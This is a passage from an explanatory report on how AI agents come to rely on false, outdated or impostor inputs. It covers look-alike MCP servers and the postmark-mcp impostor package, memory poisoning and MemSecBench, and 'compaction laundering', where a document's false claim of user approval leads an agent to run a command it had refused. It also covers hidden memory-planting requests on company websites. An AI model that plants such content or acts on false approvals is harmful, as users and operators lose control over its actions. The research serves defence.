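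This can easily happen to the support agent. It might look for confirmation in the help centre, but a program generates that text from the policy page. It might look at last month's refunds and find several above $200, because other agents paid them after reading the same false page. In Shmueli's test, an agent that doubted the documentation in a later session could check the project's guidelines and find the fake package confirmed there, because an earlier agent had added it.

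Repeating a query has the same weakness. In the code test by Yang and colleagues, the tool distorted every number for a given problem by the same factor, so an agent that reran its calculation got the same wrong answer. Many agents made extra calls when the results were wrong.

*FinVeriQA* (2026), a system that answers questions about companies' financial filings, shows how an answer based on the wrong evidence can pass a check. Its validator confirms that every number in an answer comes from the system's own calculations and that every cited passage exists. In a live trial in November 2026, its developers asked about changes in NVIDIA's revenue and margins and about the tone of Alphabet's latest annual report. The system answered both questions with sample data about AMD, and the validator approved both answers at the first attempt because the numbers matched the system's notes, which were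 about the wrong company.

The same paper contrasts two ways to check an answer after someone has changed a figure in a filing. The first looks for the answer's figure in the retrieved passage, so it passes any answer that copies the false figure. The second looks in the original filing, where the false figure doesn't appear. This works only because the experimenters kept an untouched original and knew which one it was.

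Adding agents doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), a group of agents reading one shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time. This happened both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge decided, even though the judge could see the original material. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide less independent information than you would expect from their number. Two copies of one model may misread a page in the same way, even if they find it separately.

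Whether sources are independent depends on where their evidence began. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) groups sources by their "evidence root", the original interview, measurement or dataset. Ten news sites that repeat one interview share a single root, while two reporters who each interviewed witnesses of the same event have separate roots. The paper's test for independence requires at least two roots among the sources that an agent cites for its main claim.

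Finding the root is harder than defining it. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a system for checking technical claims, estimates how independent sources are by looking at shared authors, institutions and citation links, and gives overlapping sources less weight. That makes sense for scientific papers, but a company's help page, search index and chatbot script usually list no authors or citations. An agent therefore can't tell that all three came from one policy file unless somebody has recorded it. If that file is the only place where the company wrote down its refund limit, the agent has no second root to find and would have to ask the person who set the limit.

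## Whether a genuine document is still current

Even if an agent traces every copy of the refund limit back to the company's own policy file, the figure in that file may be a year old. The company wrote the file and nobody has altered it, so checks on origin and integrity pass.

The four views first disagree here, about how much of the problem requires an attacker. A company that worries mainly about forgers will spend its money on keys and signatures, which do little about a genuine page that is out of date, while one that expects mostly accidents will spend it on keeping documents current. Peng and colleagues found 40 candidate cases in ordinary coding sessions, which suggests that accidents matter but doesn't show how common they are compared with attacks.

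Documents go out of date in two ways. The company may have *replaced* a document while old copies stay in circulation, as with the refund limit that fell to $200 in March. Or it may have *neglected* to update the document after the facts changed, so even the newest version is wrong. A replaced document is easier to catch, because a newer version exists to compare it with.

### An outdated wiki at Amazon

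In March 2026, after press reports about outages on its retail website, Amazon published its own account. It said that in one of several recent incidents its staff had reviewed, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI and says its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It adds that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

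The press account is broader. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an article in Fortune, relays Financial Times reporting that the website had four serious incidents in a single week, including one in which shoppers couldn't check out for six hours. The newspaper also reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted that mention before the meeting.

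There is no good basis for blaming the six-hour outage on the wiki. Fortune's headline connects the two, but the article doesn't. Amazon calls the incidents separate and unrelated, and doesn't say which one involved the advice.

The engineer made the change and could have checked the advice first, so this isn't a provenance failure by an agent acting alone. If an agent had permission to make the same change, no person would have been there to check the advice before it acted. Amazon's account is too short to show whether a newer page had replaced the wiki page or nobody had kept it up to date.

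### Models with old and new documents

A search can return both an old policy and the new one, leaving the model to choose between them. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models choose the newer information, using facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. Each question had a current answer and an outdated one, with a passage supporting each. The models received the current date, the date each passage last changed, and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

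With one current passage and two that didn't contain the answer, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of the questions correctly. Adding one outdated passage lowered this to 80.8% and raised the share of wrong or misleading answers from 4.3% to 14.6%. Llama did better with the newest passage first (88.0%) than with the oldest first (74.4%). The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did much better with the oldest first (61.7% against 40.8%), so no single order would suit every model.

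Those models date from 2024, but newer ones also have trouble. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 644 customs documents that Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. In one task, the prompt contained official clauses followed by a statement that gave the wrong version of a rule. The best score on the task's 116 questions was 25.1% when a search had supplied the clauses and 27.6% when the models had the full source documents.

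An answer with the wrong date could earn nothing, and the questions were hard even without a false statement. But when the models had the full documents and only had to find the rule in force on a given date, the best scored 75.3%. The false statement probably explains much of the difference, though the two tasks used different questions.

The date a document stops applying helps a model more than the date it was published. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules, including the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. In the main test, where models saw only the outdated document, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 74 of 83 medical questions that it had answered correctly without the document.

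For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and his coauthors kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date of the question, so that the document was valid in one run and obsolete in the other. The dates alone changed the answers slightly. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 when the end date appeared in a sentence and in all 50 when it appeared in a table. Smaller models improved less.

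Always preferring the newest text would be simpler, but it would sometimes be wrong. *TimelyRAG* (2026), a study of searches over changing policies, includes "legacy exception rules", under which some people may still follow an older version. For example, a customer who bought a lamp in February might be entitled to the February policy. The newest text can also be a rumour. The test collection in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes recent chat messages that contradict the official policy.

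A search engine that favours recent documents also misses some useful ones. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour newer documents, the chance of finding an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the chance of finding a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%.

### How ContextNest retires old versions

ContextNest is meant to keep replaced documents away from the agent. It stores an organisation's documents in a "vault", where each has an author, a version number and a status of draft or published. An agent that asks for a document gets the latest published version unless it requests an earlier one. Once the $200 policy was published in March, agents would therefore get it by default instead of the $500 policy, though an auditor could still find the $500 policy in the history.

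Every document has a *steward*, a person responsible for it. An organisation can appoint stewards for single documents, folders, tags or the whole vault. In "governed" mode, a reviewer must approve each new version before agents can read it, and nobody may approve their own work. The reviewer might also catch a mistyped limit. The default mode, "ungoverned", approves new documents automatically.

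ContextNest protects each document's history with a chain of hashes, as Agent Flight Recorder does for logs. Each chain hash also covers the version number, the editor and the time, so checking the chain would reveal that somebody had backdated the March edit to January. The chain doesn't prevent such changes, and Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that someone with write access can change both the content and the hashes.

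Whenever somebody publishes a document, ContextNest creates a numbered *checkpoint* that lists the current version and chain hash of every published document. When an agent reads a document, the system records the document's version and the checkpoint. Because the old text stays attached to this input record, the company could rebuild the vault as it stood when the agent paid the $350.

Sulpovar and colleagues wrote outdated versions of six documents and asked 30 questions whose answers differed between the old and new versions. They compared governed selection, which picked published documents by type and tag, with an ordinary keyword search, run once with the old versions in the index and once without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers.

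| Method | Correct answers | Average input |
|---|---|---|
| Governed selection | 97% | 215 tokens (word fragments) |
| Keyword search, old versions included | 93% | 655 tokens |
| Keyword search, old versions removed | 90% | 725 tokens |

Each gap is one question, and removing the old versions didn't raise the keyword search's score. One failure did come from an outdated version, which led the model to describe an error format that the organisation had dropped. In another failure, unrelated to age, both keyword searches missed the document that defined a serious incident, while governed selection found it by its tags. In a separate test of ten questions with no old versions present, the model answered nine correctly with keyword search and eight with governed selection.

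Sulpovar has a financial interest in PromptOwl, which maintains ContextNest, and the team wrote both the outdated documents and the questions. They present the result as a demonstration rather than a benchmark. The case for ContextNest rests more on its design than on this result, since an agent can't act on an old version it never receives.

They also ran 50 queries 20 times each on 1,060 documents. Governed selection and keyword search each returned the same documents every time, but embedding search returned different sets for 40 of the 50 queries. They had rebuilt its index between some runs, as a company might. A company that repeats an embedding search to find out what its agent read may therefore get different documents.

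ContextNest does much less about neglected documents. It treats a published page as current until somebody publishes a newer version, so a wiki page that nobody has touched for three years would still reach the agent as the latest approved version.

### How EA-Graph separates evidence from freshness

The conclusions an agent draws from a document can also go out of date when the document changes. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) addresses this problem for coding agents. Suppose an agent confirms that a program charges VIP customers the right price and makes a note of it. The supplier of the price table then delivers a new version with one number changed. The program still runs, and nothing in the note shows that the conclusion no longer holds.

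EA-Graph gives each recorded fact two separate grades. *Evidence* is unknown, partial or proven, depending on how well the fact was supported. *Freshness* is fresh or stale, depending on whether the source has changed since. Separate grades allow a fact to be marked both proven and stale, whereas a single confidence score could rank a well-supported old fact above a weakly supported new one.

The system stores a hash of the exact piece of the source that the agent relied on for a conclusion, such as one entry in the price table. Before reusing the conclusion, it recomputes the hash. If the hash has changed, the system marks the conclusion stale and withholds it, however strong the original evidence was. Hashing whole files would be simpler but would raise far too many false alarms. In the projects that Hsu and colleagues tested, it would have flagged about 88 of 96 program functions when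 changes had affected only about 17.

When the agent learns that an entry has changed but can't see the new value, EA-Graph marks the conclusion "unprovable", and the agent can report that it doesn't know. The program may keep the last verified value in the meantime, because it may still be correct even without proof.

Hsu and colleagues generated seven software projects, changed the material each depended on, and asked agents which earlier conclusions still held. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median F1 of 100 with EA-Graph, compared with 27.0 with ordinary written notes and 28.6 with no notes. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100 with EA-Graph, 97.1 with notes and 100 with no notes, so they found no significant benefit from EA-Graph for Sonnet. Sonnet often worked out the changes itself by comparing the new material with the existing program, which may be harder in a large project.

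The agent still has to act sensibly on the warning. One Haiku session dismissed part of a correct list of stale conclusions and scored 36.4. Another identified every affected function and then broke the whole program while trying to repair it. EA-Graph also gives no warning when a source changes if nobody recorded that source as relevant. If the agent's note on the refund limit points to the policy page but not to a separate page of exceptions, EA-Graph will not flag a change to the exceptions.

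### Expiry dates, revocation and re-reading

A producer can include an expiry date in a signed document, and software can check the date without contacting anyone. But if the company signs its refund policy on 1 March for 90 days and lowers the limit on 10 March, old copies will pass the check until 30 May. Signing for one day at a time would reduce this delay to a day at most, though the agents would have to stop work if the company missed a signature.

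Software updates posed a similar problem long before LLM agents existed. An attacker who can't forge an update may still be able to send a computer a genuine old one with a known security flaw. The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software securely, counters this with signed lists of the available files. Each list has a version number, and the computer rejects any list numbered lower than the last one it accepted.

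The attacker could instead keep sending the same old list to hide newer ones from the computer. The lists therefore expire. The publisher frequently re-signs one small file that identifies the latest list, to avoid re-signing everything each day.

The same arrangement would expose a refund policy that had since been replaced, whether an attacker or a slow search index had supplied it. It wouldn't expose a policy that nobody had updated, because even the newest version would be out of date. An expiry date on the policy can help by forcing somebody to review it, provided they don't renew it without reading it.

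*Revocation* is a producer's announcement that a document no longer applies. It can take effect at once, but the agent has to check for it, and the record of revocations has to be complete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when the record is incomplete. Four models reviewed answers that cited outdated internet standards. The models had the titles, dates and summaries of both the old standards and their replacements. When they also had a correct record of which standards had been replaced, they caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would.

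For 24 of the 48 standards, the researchers then removed the entry, so that the record listed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each model caught:

| Model | With no record | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every model did worse with an incomplete record than with none. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. Warning the first three models that the record was incomplete helped them catch most of the outdated standards they had missed, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid. The test covers only one collection of documents, and the models were reviewing answers rather than acting. Still, a company that gives its agents a list of withdrawn policies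 should expect them to treat a missing entry as proof that a policy is current.

A good record also keeps facts that are no longer current. The system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) stores each fact with the dates it was valid and a pointer to any fact that replaced it. Ordinary searches return only current facts, but the old ones remain available for questions about the past, such as which refund limit applied in February.

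The remaining option is to read the source again just before acting. *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the company ChainIT (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), proposes this for payments. A record stating that a person may approve payments never changes, but software checks whether it is still valid each time someone relies on it. A recent saved copy of the record's status may be enough for a low-risk payment, but a high-risk payment requires a live check.

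Re-reading works only if it reaches the original. If the support agent searches the index that holds the old page again, it will find $500 again. The source must also be available, and it can change between the second reading and the payment. Santos-Grueiro's indivisible step closes that gap. For a refund limit in the company's own system, a live check takes little effort and catches the March change immediately. Expiry dates suit documents that agents have to use when they can't reach the source.

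### What each view can do about staleness

| View | Replaced document | Neglected document |
|---|---|---|
| Record the inputs | Shows afterwards which actions relied on the old version | Shows which actions to review once somebody notices the error |
| Authenticate the knowledge | Rejects the old version if the signed information includes an expiry date or a current version number | Rejects it only after it expires |
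| Limit its influence | Blocks the action if a live source must confirm the fact | Blocks the action only if the second source is right |
| Have the agent check it | Can find the newer version, but may still follow the old one | Can compare the page with whatever it describes, if the agent has access |

Signatures prevent anyone from extending an expiry date without being detected. Labels that only identify the source don't show whether a policy is current, because the old and new versions both come from the same company. The most dependable way to handle replaced documents is for ordinary software to look up the current version before the model sees anything.

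An agent has more to do when documents are neglected. If it reads in an old wiki that a server has four disks, it can query the server to check. It can't check a refund limit this way, because the limit is whatever the company decides. If a manager announced a new limit in a meeting and nobody edited the policy, the agent can't discover the change by reading. The company needs a steward who knows about the decision and updates the page.

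## Whether the agent reached the intended server

An up-to-date refund policy doesn't help if the agent asks somebody else's server for it. In the refund case, one possible cause was that the agent had reached an outsider's server with a name similar to that of the company's policy server.

The four views also differ on whether a careful model can make up for not having verified a server's identity. Supporters of the fourth view can argue that a good model will notice two tools that look alike and ask the user which one to use. Supporters of authentication can answer that neither the model nor the user can choose correctly without evidence of who runs each server.

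### How an agent finds its tools

An agent's software contains an MCP *client*, which connects to context servers. The client sends each server a tools/list request, and the server returns a definition of every tool it offers. The model reads the definitions and picks a tool. The client then sends that tool's server a tools/call request with the arguments. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model can find and call tools automatically, though a person should always be able to refuse a call.

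A tool's definition contains its name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its arguments. It may also include a display title, icons, the format of the results and "annotations" that describe how the tool behaves. Whoever runs the server writes all of this. Clients must distrust the annotations unless they come from a trusted server, but a client can apply that rule only if it knows which server it has reached.

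Each tool on a server should have a unique name, but nobody coordinates names between operators, so two servers may both offer a tool called "search". The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients distinguish such tools, for instance by putting a server identifier in front of each name. It advises against using the name a server gives itself as that identifier, because two servers may share that name too.

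In the refund case, the company's server and the outsider's could both offer a tool called search_policy. Line 2 of the action log would look the same whichever server had answered.

### Two tools that look alike

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, call this error *tool-provider misbinding*: a request meant for one provider goes to a tool run by another. They describe a tool *t* by what the model can see of it,

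attr(*t*) = {*n*, *d*, *σ*, *m*}

where *n* is the name, *d* the description, *σ* the format of the arguments and *m* any other metadata. The provider isn't on the list. If two tools match on all four items, no model can tell from the definitions which is genuine, however capable it is. With a verified provider *p*, the list becomes

attr⁺(*t*) = {*n*, *d*, *σ*, *m*, *p*}

Anbiaee and colleagues tested what models do without that fifth item. They connected a client to two servers, one offering a genuine tool that fetches and stores a dataset and the other offering a rival tool. The rival's operator had no control over the client, the model or the genuine server. The researchers varied how closely the rival tool resembled the genuine one across twelve conditions. In each condition, they gave each of five models ten versions of the same request, five times each, for a total of 50 trials per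 model.

The models almost never chose a rival that differed clearly from the genuine tool. In four conditions with low similarity, none of them did so in 1,000 trials, so the mere presence of a second server wasn't enough to mislead them. The results were very different when the match was close:

| Model | Chose the rival | Asked the user | Chose the genuine tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
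| Qwen3.7 Max | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 94% | 0% |

No model ever chose the genuine tool. Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but this couldn't help much because the tool definitions contained no verified provider to check against.

Three models chose the rival every time, which is odd because a model that can't tell two tools apart might be expected to pick the genuine one in about half of the trials. Some incidental feature of the setup may have influenced the choice, so the 100% rate probably doesn't apply to every look-alike server. But an even split would still mean that the models were choosing without knowing who ran the tools.

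In a second condition with a close match, Claude chose the rival in 26% of trials and asked in the other 74%. When the researchers offered ten rivals instead of one, its rate of wrong choices rose to 16% in the first condition and 42% in the second.

Results were mixed when a rival tool partly resembled the genuine one. Some models chose rivals whose names were nothing like the genuine tool's, so a client that only rejects duplicate names wouldn't prevent the error.

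Anbiaee and colleagues also measured whether a model made the same choice when they repeated a request. In the close match shown in the table, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 made the same wrong choice every time. A company that tests its agent by repeating a request and looking for changes would miss this error.

The study covers one simple task with mock data, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer leading models. Newer models may ask more often, as Claude did. The rates could therefore change a good deal, but a more capable model can't determine a provider's identity from a definition that doesn't contain it.

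### What asking the user achieves

Claude mostly avoided a silent error by asking, which is an advantage if the alternative is sending a customer's data to a stranger. Anbiaee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that asking doesn't establish who provides a tool. It passes the question to the user, who can't answer it any better than the model if they see only two similar names and descriptions.

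The user can answer well if the client also shows something tied to each server, such as the address an administrator entered in the settings. But the identity then comes from the client and the administrator, and ordinary software could have used it to pick the right server without asking the user.

The researchers scored each trial by a logged identifier for the server that received the call, rather than by the name of the chosen tool, because both tools sometimes had the same name. An input record needs the same identifier so that a company can later find out which server supplied the $500 limit.

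Asking also takes people's time. In one condition, Claude never chose a rival, but it asked the user in 22% of trials with one rival and in every trial with ten. A support agent that so often asks users about its own tools would save the company little work.

Anbiaee and colleagues suggest signed lists of tools, permanent identifiers tied to a provider, hashes of argument formats, and enforcement by the client. They tested none of these, so the study is better evidence for the problem than for a particular remedy.

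### What MCP's authorisation rules verify

MCP has rules for controlling access to servers, based on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a typical exchange runs as follows:

1. The client calls the server without permission. The server refuses and points to a file that names its *authorization server*, the service that grants access.
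2. The client looks up that service, records its identifier (the "issuer") and opens a browser page where the user approves the request.
3. The service returns a code, and the client exchanges it for an access token, a temporary pass made out for this particular context server.
4. The client includes the token in each request, and the context server must reject any token made out for a different server.

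The last step addresses the old problem of an outsider misusing a genuine message. If the support agent gives a token to the look-alike server, the outsider can't use it at the company's real policy server, because the token specifies the look-alike's address.

But these rules mainly establish whether the agent may use the server, not whether the company meant it to. The outsider's server can direct the client to an authorization server that the outsider also runs. The user approves, the issuer matches, and the token names the address that the agent has reached. Every check passes because the client relied on the outsider's server to tell it which authorization server to use.

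According to the specification, checking the issuer gives no protection if the client got the expected issuer from an unvalidated source. Authorisation is also optional, and its rules apply only to servers that a client reaches over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Servers that run on the user's computer and exchange data directly with the client get their credentials from that computer instead.

### The July 2026 release

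In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers released a *stateless* version. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it removes the opening handshake between client and server and the session they could then share, so every request carries the information the server needs to process it. Any copy of a server can then answer any request, which makes large services easier to run.

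The release also tightened authorisation. If an authorization server's reply includes its issuer, the client must compare this with the issuer it recorded earlier. The client must also keep each authorization server's credentials separate. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that such changes make a credential from one setting less likely to work in another. These changes apply established OAuth practice to agents and don't add a new way to recognise a server.

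Every server must now answer a server/discover request, which returns the protocol versions and features it supports and should include its name and software version. Servers should also put their name and version in every result. The Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that servers report the name and version themselves and the protocol doesn't verify them, so they don't confirm a server's identity. They are for display, logging and debugging, and clients shouldn't use them for security decisions. If the outsider's server reports the company's name, a log that stores this name will repeat that false claim for every answer.

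*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) distinguishes between permission to make a call, the operator's own record of the call, and evidence that an outsider can check. Siddique promotes cMCP, an open-source program that checks calls inside a protected area of a processor and signs a record of each decision. So far, the evidence covers the gateway that carries the agent's calls, but not the server that answers them. It could show that the agent called search_policy under an approved set of rules, but not that the answer came from the company.

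The Model Context Protocol maintainers' August 2026 roadmap leaves most of this gap open. The maintainers plan a standard way for servers to recognise agents, but the support agent needs a way to recognise servers. They are also continuing work on "Server Cards", files that describe a server to clients before they connect.

### Registries and names

A company can avoid some of the danger by choosing servers from a registry instead of searching for a familiar name. The official registry, still in preview, ties each server's name to a GitHub account or a web domain. According to the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, only the owner can publish under that name. A publisher can prove control of a domain by adding a DNS record or placing a file on the website.

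An outsider can't publish under example.com without controlling that domain. But an outsider who owns a lookalike domain can publish under the lookalike, and somebody still has to notice the difference. The registry also leaves code scanning to others, so a verified publisher can distribute a harmful server.

The official registry probably wouldn't list the support agent's policy server, because it doesn't accept servers on private networks. Its maintainers recommend that companies run their own registries for these. Otherwise, according to an Internet-Draft on the IETF's site, operators have to rely on addresses written into their settings, lists they keep by hand, or proprietary methods. A list kept by hand may be enough for a company with a handful of internal servers.

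### The postmark-mcp package

Impostor servers have already appeared outside the laboratory. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported a malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public collection of software packages. According to Koi, a developer had copied the code of a genuine server for the email service Postmark, available on GitHub, and published it on npm under the same name. Fifteen versions worked normally, but the next, version 1.0.16, secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September.

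Postmark confirmed the impersonation and the secret copying in a notice to its users. The company was not involved in the package and hadn't published its own server on npm.

The developer didn't reply when Koi asked for an explanation, but deleted the package from npm. This didn't remove it from the machines of people who had already installed it, where it could go on copying emails. Postmark told users to uninstall the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

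The extent of the damage is uncertain. Koi, which sells a product that blocks such packages, estimated that the attack affected about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth were in active use. Koi's report describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the harmful version. If that date is right, few teams can have relied on the package for long.

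A careful model would have had little to notice. The tool sent the email the user asked for, and the extra copy was sent inside the tool, where the model couldn't see it. If the user had installed only this package, no genuine Postmark server was connected, so the model didn't have two similar tools to ask about. In the flight-reservation test by Zhao and colleagues, hiding the second record likewise left the model with no alternatives to ask about.

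Checking the publisher before installation could have exposed the impostor, because the npm account wasn't Postmark's. This would have helped less if the user knowingly trusted the developer, since the harmful version came from the same account as the earlier ones. Koi reports that nothing else changed in that version, so the tool's definition was presumably the same and an MCPS signature on it would still have matched. Catching the change would have required checking the program's code.

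OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), a June entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a more recent case, in which an npm package impersonated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. The model's behaviour was irrelevant because the package sent out details of the user's computer, including its name on the network, as soon as somebody installed it, before an agent could have questioned the tool.

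### Which view the evidence favours

The evidence here favours authentication. Claude's questions show that a careful model can prevent many silent errors, but only when it can see both the genuine tool and the impostor. In the npm cases, a person made the decisive mistake by choosing the wrong package before the model had any choice to make.

The other views also depend on verifying the server's identity. A rule that only the company's policy server may set refund limits is ineffective if an outsider's server can impersonate it. An input record can identify the outsider's server afterwards only if it stores more than the name the server reported.

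Authentication can be simple. An administrator can enter the policy server's address in the client's settings, and the client can send every question about refund limits there, whatever other servers offer. A web certificate can then confirm that the client has reached that address. This works well for a support agent that uses the same few servers every day, but much less well for an agent that looks for new servers as it works, because nobody has decided in advance which ones it should trust.

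A verified server can still return false data, as the altered code database showed, but the company would at least know whose data to correct.

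## Whether stored memory keeps its origin

A company that has verified its policy server can still lose track of where a refund limit came from once an agent writes the limit into memory. The note may contain "$500" without the server's address, the date or the country, and later agents will read the note instead of the page on the server.

Three of the four views depend on information that may be lost after the first reading. An input record has to link the stored note to the page it came from. A signature covers only the text that the producer signed. A limit on untrusted sources works only while the label "untrusted" stays attached. Supporters of the fourth view can reply that a careful agent will recheck a remembered fact, but it then needs to know where to look.

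### How a policy loses its conditions

Suppose the company's Australian finance manager publishes this rule on 2 May: "Support agents in Australia may refund up to $500 without approval until 30 June." The table tracks the rule through an agent's memory.

| Step | What the agent has | What the agent no longer has |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The full rule, on the manager's page | Nothing is missing |
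| Writing | "Australia: refunds up to $500 need no approval" | The author and the end date |
| Summarising | "Standard refund limit: $500" | The country |
| Retrieval | The same note, as the best match for an Ohio order in August | Any sign that the rule had conditions |
| Action | A $350 payment and a new note, "Paid $350 under the standard limit" | A reason to doubt the first note |

Each change is reasonable when it happens. Summaries are supposed to drop detail, and an agent that handles only Australian orders has little reason to write "Australia" in every note. A hash wouldn't reveal the loss, because the agent wrote the shorter note itself and nobody has changed it since. The last step also makes the payment look like a second source, even though it was based on the first note.

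In *memory poisoning*, an attacker deliberately gets a false or harmful item into an agent's memory. O'Flaherty (2026) explains in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the item can then affect a conversation weeks later, even if the attacker takes no part in it.

According to *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026), the AgentPoison attack showed in 2024 that a few malicious entries in a memory or knowledge base could control what an agent retrieves. A year later, the MINJA attack showed that someone could insert harmful records into memory just by querying the agent. Neither study followed a false memory from storage through a verified outside effect to the memory's removal.

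### MemSecBench

*MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows stored information through to the agent's later actions, in 310 test cases about programming, daily life and office work. In one example, a supplier's document contains a payment instruction valid until 30 June. The agent stores the instruction without the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

Each case has three stages. In the Write stage, the agent comes across harmful content during an ordinary task and may store it. Chen and colleagues then make two copies of the resulting memory. In the Execute stage, an agent with one copy gets a new task that doesn't mention the harmful content. In the Forget stage, an agent with the other copy has to compare its memory with authoritative files and correct what is unsafe. The researchers ran every case on 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory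 systems and three models.

| Stage | What happened | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The memory accepted a new entry | 91.1% of all cases |
| Write | The entry kept the harmful meaning | 84.2% of all cases |
| Execute | The agent recalled it in the later task | 76.1% of all cases |
| Execute | The agent adopted it | 53.7% of all cases |
| Execute | The whole chain ended in a harmful outside effect | 50.3% of all cases |
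| Forget | The agent removed or neutralised the harmful content | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
| Forget | Every true memory that the case required survived | 62.5% of poisoned cases |
| Forget | Both of these | 56.1% of poisoned cases |

Storage and recall filtered out little. The largest drop came when the agent decided whether to rely on what it had recalled, which suggests this is a good place for a further check.

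No memory system was safest in every setting. A-MEM allowed a clean repair in 88 to 93% of poisoned cases with one agent program, but in only 21 to 49% with the other. A company therefore has to test the combination it uses. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, and a language model judged most outcomes. It agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample. The rates cover only cases where harmful content has already reached the agent, so they don't measure how often attackers get it there.

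Chen and colleagues assign each case one of seven failure mechanisms. Three of them cover errors that can lead to a wrong refund:

- In a *provenance or authority failure*, the agent treats a weak source as authoritative or lets it override a stronger one, whether or not the content is true.
- In a *scope or condition failure*, the agent applies a rule beyond the people, tasks or exceptions it was meant for.
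- In a *temporal validity failure*, the agent treats expired information as current.

The August refund involves failures of scope and temporal validity, but not of authority, because the manager was entitled to publish the rule. A fourth mechanism, *memory composition failure*, covers summaries and merged entries that change the meaning of what the agent stored. The researchers chose the mix of cases, so the number in each category doesn't show which failure is most common in practice.

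### Summaries that turn a document's words into the user's

Coding agents summarise their own work even without a separate memory system. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long session the agent writes a summary, discards the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. Programmers call this *compaction*.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested whether these summaries keep the user's words separate from a document's, using the summarising code and prompts of nine open-source coding agents with three models. A document that the agent had read falsely claimed that the user had already approved a certain command. Dabirsiaghi counted how often the summary recorded the claim as the user's own approval.

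In five of the nine agents, the software turns the whole conversation into one plain text before the model summarises it. These agents recorded the false approval in 87 to 100% of runs, with 15 runs per agent. The other four keep the speaker of every message in a separate field and never recorded the false approval. Both groups used the same models, so the difference came from the surrounding code. Converting the conversation to plain text discarded the reliable record of who said what, and no model could recover it from the text alone.

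For the same reason, instructions to the summarising model helped only partly. When Dabirsiaghi added one agent's anti-injection rule to a plain-text conversation, the share of false claims that got through fell by 7, 21 and 26 percentage points for models from three companies, but it was still 46 to 62%.

When the summary contained a false approval, the agent ran the command in five of five trials in short sessions and two of five in very long ones. A genuine approval gave the same counts, so the agents in the long sessions were more cautious about the command in general and weren't detecting the false claim.

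Dabirsiaghi also ran complete sessions with one of the products, using a harmless command. The agent first inspected the command and refused to run it. After compaction, it ran the command in three of six sessions with the false claim and in none of five without it. These samples are small, and in one more session without the claim, the agent ran the command before any compaction. In one session, the summary preserved the agent's security concerns but then recorded that the user had approved the command anyway.

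The remedy is to keep the speaker's role outside the text, as the four agents in the second group already do. For the other agents, Dabirsiaghi tested a program that compares each statement the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages, which the software still holds. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of the legitimate ones. An attacker who knows about the check might get more false attributions past it, but nobody has tested that.

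### Promotional memories outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants that the public uses. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, which it found by reviewing links in email traffic over 60 days. The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and legal services. Most put a button on their website that offered to summarise a page with an AI assistant but also carried a hidden request for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

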